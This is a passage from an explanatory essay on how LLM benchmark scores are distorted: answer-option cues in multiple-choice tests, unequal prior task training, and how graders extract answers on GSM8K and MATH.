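exploitation = M − [F + (1 − F)/n]

The part in square brackets is the expected score of a model that answers every question it can solve and guesses on the rest. Suppose a model solves 60% of the questions without options and 90% with four options. Guessing on the rest would raise its score to 70%, so the remaining 20 points count as exploitation.

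This formula also helps separate exploitation from format competence. If a model has trouble giving the right letter, its M falls, which makes exploitation look smaller. Better symbol binding can raise M towards the value in square brackets, but can't raise it above that value on its own.

All the models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Nearly every model kept an advantage after the correction for guessing, and the advantage tended to be largest for reasoning models. Working out a slightly wrong answer and then choosing the closest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

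The measure has a ceiling, which can hide exploitation by the best models. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.3% of the questions without options, and guessing among four options on the rest would raise its score to 83%. Its measured exploitation therefore couldn't exceed 17 points, even with a perfect score on the test with options.

In another condition, models without built-in reasoning worked out an answer first, then saw the options and had to respond with a single letter. Raman and colleagues gave credit if either the written answer or the letter was right. All but one of the models still did better when they saw the options from the start, even after subtracting what each model could get from the options alone. The models had to give a letter in both cases, so answering with a letter cannot have caused the difference. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores are a good guide to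 performance without options as long as the model finishes reasoning before it sees them.

The 30 to 40 points shouldn't be taken as an exact measure of inflation, because removing the options also changes how answers are marked and requires the model to produce an answer itself. A program marked the answers given without options by comparing them with a reference, and no human or language model checked whether a differently worded answer meant the same thing. The team kept only questions whose reference answers the program could handle, but the program could still have rejected some correct answers, which would lower F and make exploitation look larger. A model can also recognise a right answer that it couldn't have produced, and for some purposes this counts as knowledge.

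Exploiting the answer options can raise a tuned model's score above what it could achieve without them, but practice at answering with letters cannot. If tuning teaches a model both to answer with letters and to reason about the options, a rise in its letter score will include both effects, along with any real improvement at solving the problems.

### Options without a question

Raman and colleagues also showed the models the options without the questions. Every reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning model. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance, and all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, where chance is 50%. The options evidently contain a good deal of information about the answers.

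They then replaced one option in each set with a statement that no other option is correct, which was true a quarter of the time. This cut the reasoning models' lead over other models from 12.6 to 5.3 points. The lead shrank partly because the reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, apparently treating the questions as trick questions.

Adding more and harder wrong options was less reliable. Most models exploited MMLU-Pro less than MMLU, but two Mistral models exploited it more, and nearly all models still beat chance. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks often gives a false impression of the mistake it made.

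Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that scoring above chance in such a test is often not cheating. They gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. They also read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others used knowledge the test was meant to measure, such as rejecting an option about a food chain because spiders eat insects, not grass.

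The models also tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, when a model did this and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, although none of the guesses matched the original wording exactly. Written reasoning also doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. The reasoning in this study passed three checks, including one for whether it mentioned clues that the researchers had planted, but they treat it only as soft evidence.

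They suggest fixing questions whose options give the answer away. One question asked which item could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the team replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer got the answer right.

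A filter that stops one model from guessing answers from the options alone may not stop another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested three models on 400 legal questions that had passed such a filter. Given only the options and an English instruction, one model scored close to the 25% expected by chance, but the other two scored 33% and 52%.

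## Giving every model the same task training before the test

Changing a test's labels or hiding its options can show that a score depends on the answer format. Testers can also keep the test unchanged and give every model the same task training beforehand. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this method to find out why base models from 2024 scored so much higher on MMLU and GSM8K than slightly older ones.

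Giving every model the same task training before the test revives a practice from the 2010s, when researchers routinely fine-tuned all models on a benchmark's own training set before comparing them. After GPT-3, few-shot prompting became the usual method, but a few examples in a prompt prepare a model far less than the hundreds of thousands of practice questions that developers now often add to training.

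In a 2024 workshop version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the term "training on the test task" for putting task-related data into pretraining. In the final version, they broadened the term to cover any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. Outsiders rarely see a model's training data, so they can't measure this directly.

### Newer and older models with the same compute

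Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all with the same program and five solved examples. They split the models at November 2023, around the time technical reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining.

Models that use more computing power in pretraining score higher, so a fair comparison has to hold compute constant. The team estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this estimate, Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, used about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, used about 7.2 × 10²³. The two therefore count as roughly equal in compute, although Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters.

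The team then fitted this formula to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute. The constant r is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU. Small models score no better than guessing, so the second factor stays at zero until log C passes a threshold, c. Above c, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. The last term, ε, is the part of a score that the other terms don't explain.

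Suppose, for example, that MMLU scores start to rise from 25% at 10²² operations and gain 15 points with every tenfold increase in compute. An older model with 10²³ operations should then score 40%. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 7.3 points higher, or 47.3%.

The estimates of θ were 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, both statistically significant. The formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores on each test. The team treated each family of models as one group when calculating significance, because models in the same family aren't independent pieces of evidence. The eight Pythia models, for example, share their training data.

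### The gap after equal training

The team next fine-tuned every model with three passes through their 100,000 multiple-choice questions and tested it on MMLU again. For GSM8K, they did the same with their 600,000 worked maths problems. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer significant. On MMLU, the newer models scored slightly lower than the older ones.

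Many older models had scored at chance and gained ten points or more from the training, while newer models improved little. Before the training, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, and Qwen 1.5 looked better than both Pythia and Llama 2 at any level of compute. Afterwards, the three families followed nearly the same curve of score against compute. Qwen 1.5's developers had added instructions to its pretraining data, whereas Pythia's data probably contained few. Across all the models, the training changed a model's rank on MMLU by 4.8 places on average and by up to 16.

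The training also lowered the scale at which models begin to beat guessing. Among older models, it fell from about 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰ after practice on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, roughly the difference between Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 410 million parameters. Practice also removed most of the sudden rise in MMLU scores among larger models, a pattern researchers call "emergent". Another explanation for such rises is that accuracy hides gradual progress because it counts only fully correct answers, but the rise on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with a score based on the model's probabilities.

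These results concern efficiency, and developers who used more compute still got better models. Newer models also tended to be smaller for the same compute, which makes them cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B on these tests. The newest models in the study are from June 2024, so the figures may not apply to later ones.

### Recreating the gap on purpose

If task training caused the gap between newer and older models, giving it to some older models and not others should produce a similar gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned, on the task data, a copy of each older model trained with at least as much compute as the smallest newer one. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps are slightly larger than those between newer and older models, as expected if some newer models had little task training.

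After both the copies and the originals received further task training, the difference between them fell to 0.6 points on each test. So equal training can remove a lead known to come from practice.

The team also varied how they divided the models. In the table, the gaps after training are sizes only, whichever group was ahead.

| Groups compared | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
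|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split at November 2023 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Split at September 2023 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Split at January 2024 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| English and Chinese data vs. mostly English | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Older models with vs. without task training | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Splitting the models by language instead of by age moves several of them into the other group. Baichuan and InternLM, for instance, are older but trained on both languages, while Gemma and Llama 3 are newer but trained mainly on English. The gap still closed, so the result doesn't depend on something peculiar to the end of 2023.

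### The same questions with and without letters

A lead on MMLU could also come from leaked test questions. To check this, the team tested all the models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, scoring them both by cloze, the usual method for these benchmarks, and by answer letter. The table shows the gap in points between newer and older models.

| Test | Cloze | Letter | Letter, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
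| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer and older models scored about the same until they had to answer with a letter. On MMLU, switching from letters to cloze scoring reduced the gap between them to 0.8 points.

If newer models had memorised ARC questions with their answers, they should have assigned higher probability to the text of the right answers and so led under cloze scoring too. Leaked copies with lettered answers could be an exception, since a model might memorise only that the answer to a certain question is "B". But then the practice questions, which came from other tests, should not have helped older models catch up, because those questions don't contain the leaked answers.

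Cloze scoring compresses the differences between strong models, so the small cloze gaps would be weak evidence on their own. The equal-training experiment avoids this problem because it used letter scoring. Together, the two results are good evidence that newer models led on MMLU mostly because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions. Most of the gap can be explained without leaked test questions, though the results don't rule out leaks.

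### Harder tests

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the tests on its public leaderboard, partly because it suspected contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran five of the new tests on the same models as before, using the versions with and without the task training they had already done.

| Test | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
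| BBH (varied reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Hugging Face had chosen GPQA and MuSR because they were unlikely to have leaked, since access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still outscored older ones on both tests, but giving every model the same training on other questions removed the lead. Using a new or secret test therefore does not protect against differences in earlier task training.

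The gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH remained significant. The team suggests that the practice was a poor match for these tests, because most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. MATH also contains many more typeset equations than the practice problems. When the team removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, equal training reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant.

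That supports their explanation for MMLU-Pro, but they did no similar check for MATH. They could also attribute any gap that closes to practice and any gap that remains to inadequate practice, so no result would count as evidence that newer models were really better. To avoid this, they would have to decide beforehand how much practice is enough.

### Instruction-tuned and chat models

The main results are about base models, but an appendix repeats the comparison for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The newer models led the older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. After all 36 received the same task training, the gap fell to 0.1 points on MMLU and 2.7 on GSM8K.

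The gaps between tuned models were only a little smaller than those between base models, even though instruction data often include benchmark questions and so might be expected to even out how much practice models have had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think the gaps remained because developers in early and mid-2023 tuned models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat to give answers that people liked, whereas later developers also aimed for benchmark scores. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has practised a test's answer format.

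This experiment compares tuned models with each other rather than with their own base models, so it can't show directly how much of a tuned model's lead over its base comes from familiarity with the answer format.

### Assumptions behind the causal claim

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues claim that newer models scored higher because of task training. In their causal model, a model's date can affect its score through compute, through task training, or directly, which covers every other route, such as better pretraining data. Nobody can observe how much task training a model has had. But if fine-tuning brings all models to the same level of task training, the lead that newer models keep is the direct effect, and the part of the lead that disappears is the effect of task training.

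| Effect of being newer, in points (standard error) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through task training | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Direct | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The estimated direct effect on GSM8K is zero, but its standard error is large. Two standard errors either way is more than six points, so newer models could have an advantage of several points that this study could not detect. The MMLU estimate is more precise, but still allows for an advantage of one to two points.

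Fine-tuning can bring all models to the same level only if task training saturates, meaning that more practice eventually stops helping. Otherwise, models that had already practised during pretraining would stay ahead. The team's evidence for saturation is that older models caught up. Without saturation, the scores would be equal only if something else happened to hold newer models back by the right amount, which seems unlikely. Where a gap remained, as on MATH, this argument leaves open whether the cause was too little practice or a real advantage.

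The other assumption is that fine-tuning after pretraining has similar effects to the task training that newer models had earlier. To test this, the team trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and score. It was right 64.6% of the time for MMLU and 73.9% for GSM8K. When the older models were first fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 52% on both benchmarks, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

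The fine-tuned older models scored like newer ones, but they could have reached those scores in a different way. Some earlier exposure looks nothing like exam questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the best matches for pretraining. Even the top documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the closest example. Such documents may teach a test's subject matter more than its answer format. A classifier given only a model's compute and one score could not tell whether the model had learned from these documents or had practised answering with letters.

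### Could the training add knowledge or hide it?

Fine-tuning on 100,000 questions might teach models facts as well as how to answer with a letter. If it taught all models equally, the gap between older and newer models would remain. New facts could therefore explain the result only if older models learned more of them.

The practice set seems unlikely to teach models the knowledge they need for MMLU. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the set consists largely of reading comprehension questions, whereas MMLU tests general knowledge. They see this mismatch as a weakness of the method, but it makes the results easier to interpret. A reading comprehension question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so it gives practice in choosing a letter without teaching much law or medicine.

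GSM8K is different because worked solutions give practice in both maths and answer format, and there is no cloze version to separate the two. The 19-point gap therefore shows that newer models were better prepared, but not that the preparation was mostly about format. If a model has learned to solve more problems by studying examples, its improvement is real.

Knowledge and task skill may also be harder to separate than the method suggests. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked individual facts during a model's pretraining. The model became competent at sentence completion after 70,000 training steps, at multiple choice after 99,000, and at identifying the wrong option only after 868,000. Of the facts it had already shown in another task, 72% appeared in multiple choice by the expected step, but only 32% in sentence completion. A model that has learned both a fact and a task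 may still be unable to use that fact in that task. If fine-tuning makes such facts usable, it is hard to tell whether the model has gained knowledge or only access to knowledge it already had.

The opposite worry is that heavy training could hide real differences. In principle, it should reveal them. The formula S = kb + (1 − kb)/4, with k for knowledge and b for symbol binding, shows why. These figures are invented:

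| Model | k | b before | Score before | b after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.60 | 0.40 | 43% | 0.95 | 68% |
| Newer, same knowledge | 0.60 | 0.60 | 52% | 0.95 | 68% |
| Newer, more knowledge | 0.70 | 0.51 | 52% | 0.95 | 75% |

The two newer models look identical before training. Afterwards, the one that knows more is seven points ahead.

Real fine-tuning can also lower a model's scores, which the formula doesn't account for. At the standard learning rate (how much each training step changes the model), the scores of Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, two Olmo models and the Qwen 2 models fell, so the team used a rate ten times smaller for these. To make sure that such choices hadn't favoured older models, they also gave every newer model the best of five rates for MMLU. This moved the newer models from half a point behind to half a point ahead, a small change compared with the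 original 7.3 points.

Models with more compute still scored much higher after the training, so it didn't remove all differences between models. The study's checks show that equal training removes an artificial lead. Whether it would also preserve a real one is unknown, because the study didn't test two models that have the same compute but are known to differ in knowledge.

The method also takes a lot of computing time. Fine-tuning the models took about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics chips. In the longer version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that suitable practice data may be hard to find, and that a tester can't easily correct for a developer's training on private task data.

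### Rankings of 61 models

If different amounts of practice distort scores, they should also make model rankings differ between benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 37 base models and 24 tuned ones, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked the models on each test.

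Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the same task training before the test, τ averaged 0.52, meaning two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With the training, τ averaged 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

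Fine-tuning might create this agreement by making all the models alike in some uninteresting way. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models, before fine-tuning, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. Base models' rankings on this measure agreed well with their test rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the fine-tuned scores seem to reflect something the base models already had. Part of that is probably size, since the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and larger ones do better at almost everything. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51) because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

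After training, the base and tuned versions of most models were within five places of each other in the overall ranking. The base version was slightly ahead more often than not. This fits the view that instruction tuning mostly changes how well prepared a model is for a test, although ranks are a poor measure of how large the remaining differences are.

The selection of benchmarks may make the method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues dropped five tests because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, didn't improve after fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that many new benchmarks have no training set and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. They still recommend making equal training a default part of benchmarking. They would keep ordinary testing alongside it, because people who want to use a model as released need to know how it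 performs without extra training.

### Reinforcement learning instead of practice questions

Wang and Heckel object to fine-tuning before the test mainly because the result depends on the data used. They fine-tuned a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. The choice of dataset could therefore create or remove a gap as large as the ones the fine-tuning is meant to explain.

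One proposed method uses reinforcement learning on the test itself. The model first practises on a single example with a known answer, then works on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and the training rewards those that agree with the most common answer. The choice of the first example changed the MATH500 score by less than one point. On GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

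Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the MATH500 questions, without the answers, and the models scored almost as well on the other half. The models therefore weren't just learning particular questions, which is the concern with training on test questions.

The first step can be essential. Without it, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time on a medical diagnosis test. Nearly every response then matched the majority answer and received full reward, even though that answer was usually wrong.

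Published scores for several specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were about 27 points above the base model's on average. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same reinforcement learning, the difference nearly vanished. On MATH500, a small Llama base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while a version that other researchers had already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The scores before this training came from earlier papers, so some of the change could be due to different test settings.

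Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. A base model whose score rises from 0.6% to 40.5% after so little training must already have had much of the ability. But rewarding the most common answer does more than teach a format. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. The right answer is then the most common one, and the training can push the model towards giving it every time. Its score on that problem would then double, even if every response was already in the correct format.

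Most of the specialised models had been through similar training, so giving it to the base model should close the gap whether the training improves format, reliability or reasoning. The result shows that the gains are easy to reproduce, but it doesn't show which of these the training improved.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from a stronger model's outputs, were the one group that stayed ahead of the base models after equal training. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that learning from a stronger model can improve reasoning itself.

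## Boxed answers and the programs that mark them

On most mathematics tests, a model can do all the arithmetic correctly and still get no credit if the grader doesn't find its answer. Instruction tuning often prevents such failures, but it can also cause them.

### From a solution to a mark

To get the mark on the GSM8K problem about the farmer who earns $616 from her milk, a model has to finish its solution within the tester's length limit, put 616 where the grader reads the answer, and then stop. On GSM8K the answer often goes after the marker "####", and on harder tests it usually goes inside a box, so 616 would be written `\boxed{616}` in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The grader extracts the answer, removes things like dollar signs and commas, and compares the result with the reference answer.

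The length limit alone can sharply lower a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the tuned Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different limits. With at most 256 tokens per response, the limit cut off 59% of the responses and the model scored 51.6%. With 1,024 tokens, almost every response was complete and the model scored 93.2%. In a separate run where the model reasoned before answering, it used up all 256 tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. A model that has learned to reason at length can therefore lose marks under a limit that suits its base model.

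The score also depends on the rule for finding the answer. Verma marked the same Qwen3-8B responses in three ways. The score was 90.4% when the program took the last number in each response and 87.9% when it took the number after "####". It was only 54.6% when the program searched for phrases like "the answer is" and for equals signs, because this rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

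Comparing the extracted answer with the reference is fairly easy on GSM8K, where the answers are whole numbers. It is harder on MATH, where an answer can be a fraction, an interval or a matrix, and the same value can have several correct forms. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) first compares the two answers with a program, then uses a language model to judge whether they are equivalent when the program can't decide.

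Boxes make answer extraction very reliable. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared a program's marks with those of a language model on problems with whole-number answers. The two disagreed on 20 of the 44,982 responses that had a boxed answer or consisted of the answer alone. The other 463 disagreements were on responses where the program had to guess the answer from the wording or the last line.

This only helps if the model uses the box. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) found that most failures on MATH came from responses without a final boxed answer, rather than from expressions the program couldn't interpret. On GSM8K, where the program tried four patterns in turn, it found an answer in more than 99.9% of responses. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) is stricter, accepting only the last boxed answer and counting a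 failed extraction as wrong.

### A right answer followed by another one

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) includes a GSM8K response from an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. In the problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. The prompt contains instructions to reason step by step and then write "The final answer is:" followed by a boxed answer.

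The model halves 48 to get 24, adds the two numbers, and reaches the correct answer, 72. But it leaves out the required phrase. It then writes the label "Human" and a new problem about an odd function, and works through that too. The response ends with the formula −x² + 2x + 1.

The testing program waits for the phrase "The final answer is:". If the phrase hasn't appeared by the length limit, the program adds it together with the opening of a box, and the model fills in the rest. By then the latest problem is the one about the function, so the model will probably fill in the formula. Other rules would give different results for the same text:

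| Rule | Answer found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| First final answer | 72 | Right |
| Last number | 1 | Wrong |
| Number after "####" | None | Wrong |
| Box added at the length limit | Probably −x² + 2x + 1 | Wrong |

This model scored 8.9% on GSM8K when it had one attempt per problem and always chose the most probable token. With 32 sampled attempts per problem, it got at least one right on 95.1% of problems. A few of these correct answers may have been lucky, but the model could clearly solve far more than 8.9% of the test. After reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems, which also taught it to end its responses as required, it scored 84.0% with one attempt.

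Erkan's base model made the same mistake with the seashells. The prompt may explain why instruction tuning did not prevent it in this case. It imitated a conversation in plain text, with the labels "User" and "Assistant". If the testers did not also use Qwen's chat template, the model would have lacked the markers it had learned to associate with the end of a response.

Further tuning can even teach a model to keep writing after it has answered. *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that language models process, fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 on a mixture of chats, worked mathematics solutions, web text and code. In 275 of 1,319 GSM8K responses, the version trained without compression answered correctly and then started an unrelated problem in the style of its fine-tuning data. It scored 49% when the grader took the last number, 66% when the grader required the marker,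 and 70% when the grader used the marker if there was one and the last number otherwise. The 275 responses make up 20.8% of the total, almost exactly the 21-point difference between the lowest and highest scores.

The strict rule was much worse for a smaller Phi model with the same fine-tuning, which often left the marker out. It scored 37% when the grader required the marker and 75% under the combined rule. So taking the last number and requiring the marker are each unfair to one of the two models.

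Stronger models can also lose marks this way. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), human annotators extracted the GSM8K answers of two leading chat models of the time. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.5% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.2%. When a program took the last number as the answer instead, they scored 80.2% and 89.8%. The program therefore put GPT-4 Turbo almost ten points ahead of a model that was about equally good. It failed most often because the sentence that gave the answer ended with extra information, and in a few cases it rejected "24.0" because the reference was "24".

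### A leaderboard that required one sentence

On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the prompt for the hardest MATH problems contained five solved examples, and models had to end their solutions with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." This setup suits base models, which tend to continue a pattern in the prompt.

In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, a leaderboard user, SandInTheDunes, asked about a large gap between the mathematics scores of base and tuned models. The leaderboard's staff replied that the tuned models gave good answers in a different format from the examples, so the program marked them wrong. They said this happens regularly with models tuned to prefer particular instruction formats. They kept the format requirement at the time, arguing that users need models that can copy a format from examples, for instance when writing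 data in a fixed layout.

Hugging Face later dropped the rule. It had written a new grader, Math-Verify, which can read answers in many forms, and used it to re-evaluate all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that scores rose by an average of 4.66 points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. DeepSeek models typically put their answers in boxes, which the old grader couldn't read.

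Math-Verify also fixed errors in comparing answers, so accepting other endings explains only part of the rise. The old program treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, for example, and couldn't read intervals or matrices. Still, anyone comparing a base model with a tuned version that boxed its answers could have concluded from the old scores that tuning had badly damaged the model's mathematical ability.

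### Base and tuned models under two graders

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pairs of base and tuned models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at every problem, and its pass@20 score is the share of problems it got right at least once. On MATH500, the team used both a standard grader and Math-Verify. The table shows five of the pairs.

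| Model | Standard: tuned | Standard: base | Tuned model's lead | Math-Verify: tuned | Math-Verify: base | Tuned model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 67.2% | 29.0% | +38.2 | 64.2% | 33.6% | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.4% | 85.8% | −12.4 | 83.0% | 83.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0% | 88.8% | −10.8 | 84.4% | 85.2% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.8% | 52.6% | +7.2 | 56.8% | 53.2% | +3.6 |
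| Kimi-K2 | 94.2% | 93.8% | +0.4 | 88.6% | 89.0% | −0.4 |

After tuning, Qwen3-14B seems to solve 54 fewer problems under the standard grader, but only four fewer under Math-Verify. For Kimi-K2, the largest model, which version scores higher depends on the grader, but 0.4 points is only two problems out of 500, so neither grader found a real difference between the two versions. The tuned Llama 3B has a large lead under both graders.

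Math-Verify gave 11 of the 16 models a lower score than the standard grader did, so it isn't simply more lenient. Munjal and colleagues checked some cases by hand and found errors by both graders. Math-Verify failed to match `\dfrac{1}{4}` with `\frac{1}{4}`, which is the same fraction in a different type size. Both graders rejected the answer "C" when the reference was "(C)".

The required response format may have added to the disagreement. Tuned models had to put their working and answer into JSON, while base models wrote freely. A backslash has a special meaning in JSON, so a model that writes a LaTeX fraction without doubling the backslash produces a damaged answer. The team used a program to repair malformed JSON, mainly for missing or extra braces. Damaged LaTeX could have lowered the tuned models' scores on MATH500, but not on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers.

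The differences on GSM8K were even larger. Without solved examples in the prompt, seven of the eight base models beat their tuned versions, by up to 32.7 points.

| Model | No examples: tuned | No examples: base | 8 examples: tuned | 8 examples: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.8% | 86.5% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3B | 61.9% | 56.7% | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.0% |
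| Llama 3 70B | 58.2% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.6% | 98.9% | 95.8% | 97.9% |

Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than their own reasoning. But the scores without examples are too strange to measure reasoning. The tuned Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below the tuned Qwen3-0.6B. Four of the five largest tuned models scored between 67% and 70%, despite very different sizes. A shared problem with the prompt or the extraction would explain this better than a shared weakness in arithmetic. The tuned Qwen3-8B also solved 93% of the same test in Verma's experiment, with a single attempt per problem.

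### Twenty attempts and two ways of sampling

The comparison also favours base models because the team sampled the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they used CoT decoding, which starts each of the 20 attempts with a different one of the most probable first tokens and continues with the most probable text. For tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how randomly a model selects tokens, and at 0 the model always selects the most probable one, so many of these 20 samples were probably almost identical.

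Pass@20 gives higher scores to models whose attempts vary more, even when their single-attempt accuracy is the same. Suppose two models each have a 30% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If the first model's 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. If the second model repeats its first attempt 20 times, its chance stays at 30%.

The extraction also differed. For base models, a small language model extracted the first final answer from each response, ignoring any later questions and answers. Under that rule, the response about Natalia's clips would probably have counted as correct. This is a sensible way to find out what a base model can do, but the tuned models had to produce JSON without this help. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they paired base models with stronger sampling, and leave a test with identical sampling to future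 work.

They also report that base models did better on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations. That result is hard to rely on because the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3B have identical scores, to two decimal places, in six of the seven categories, which suggests a mistake in the data.

The tuned model came out ahead in a comparison that used ordinary accuracy instead of the best of 20 attempts. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the base version of Gemma-2-9B scored 50% on GSM8K without examples and 76% with three, compared with 86.5% for the tuned version. Three examples removed most of the gap. The base model answered only 50 problems, so its 76% has a standard error of about six points, and the remaining difference could be much smaller or larger than the measured 10.5 points.

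### When tuning makes answers harder to read

Tuned models have had trouble with required answer formats before. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, gave a range of open models five solved GSM8K problems and asked them to mark the final answer with "####". Smaller models and tuned models tended to produce more invalid answers. The usual causes were endless repetition, a missing marker, and writing a computer program instead of a solution.

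One problem was about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The chat version of Qwen1.5 14B responded with a short Python program that would print 18 when run, but the response itself doesn't contain the number. A grader that took the last number would have found 2, the price of an egg. Pythia 160M, a very small base model, repeated dollar amounts. Both responses were invalid, but only Qwen's contained a correct method.

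Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests without the chat template. When they added it for the tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3, the number of invalid answers rose significantly. They suspect that the template's markers interrupt the series of solved examples, making the model less likely to continue in the same format. The template also lowered accuracy on all six models tested in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026).

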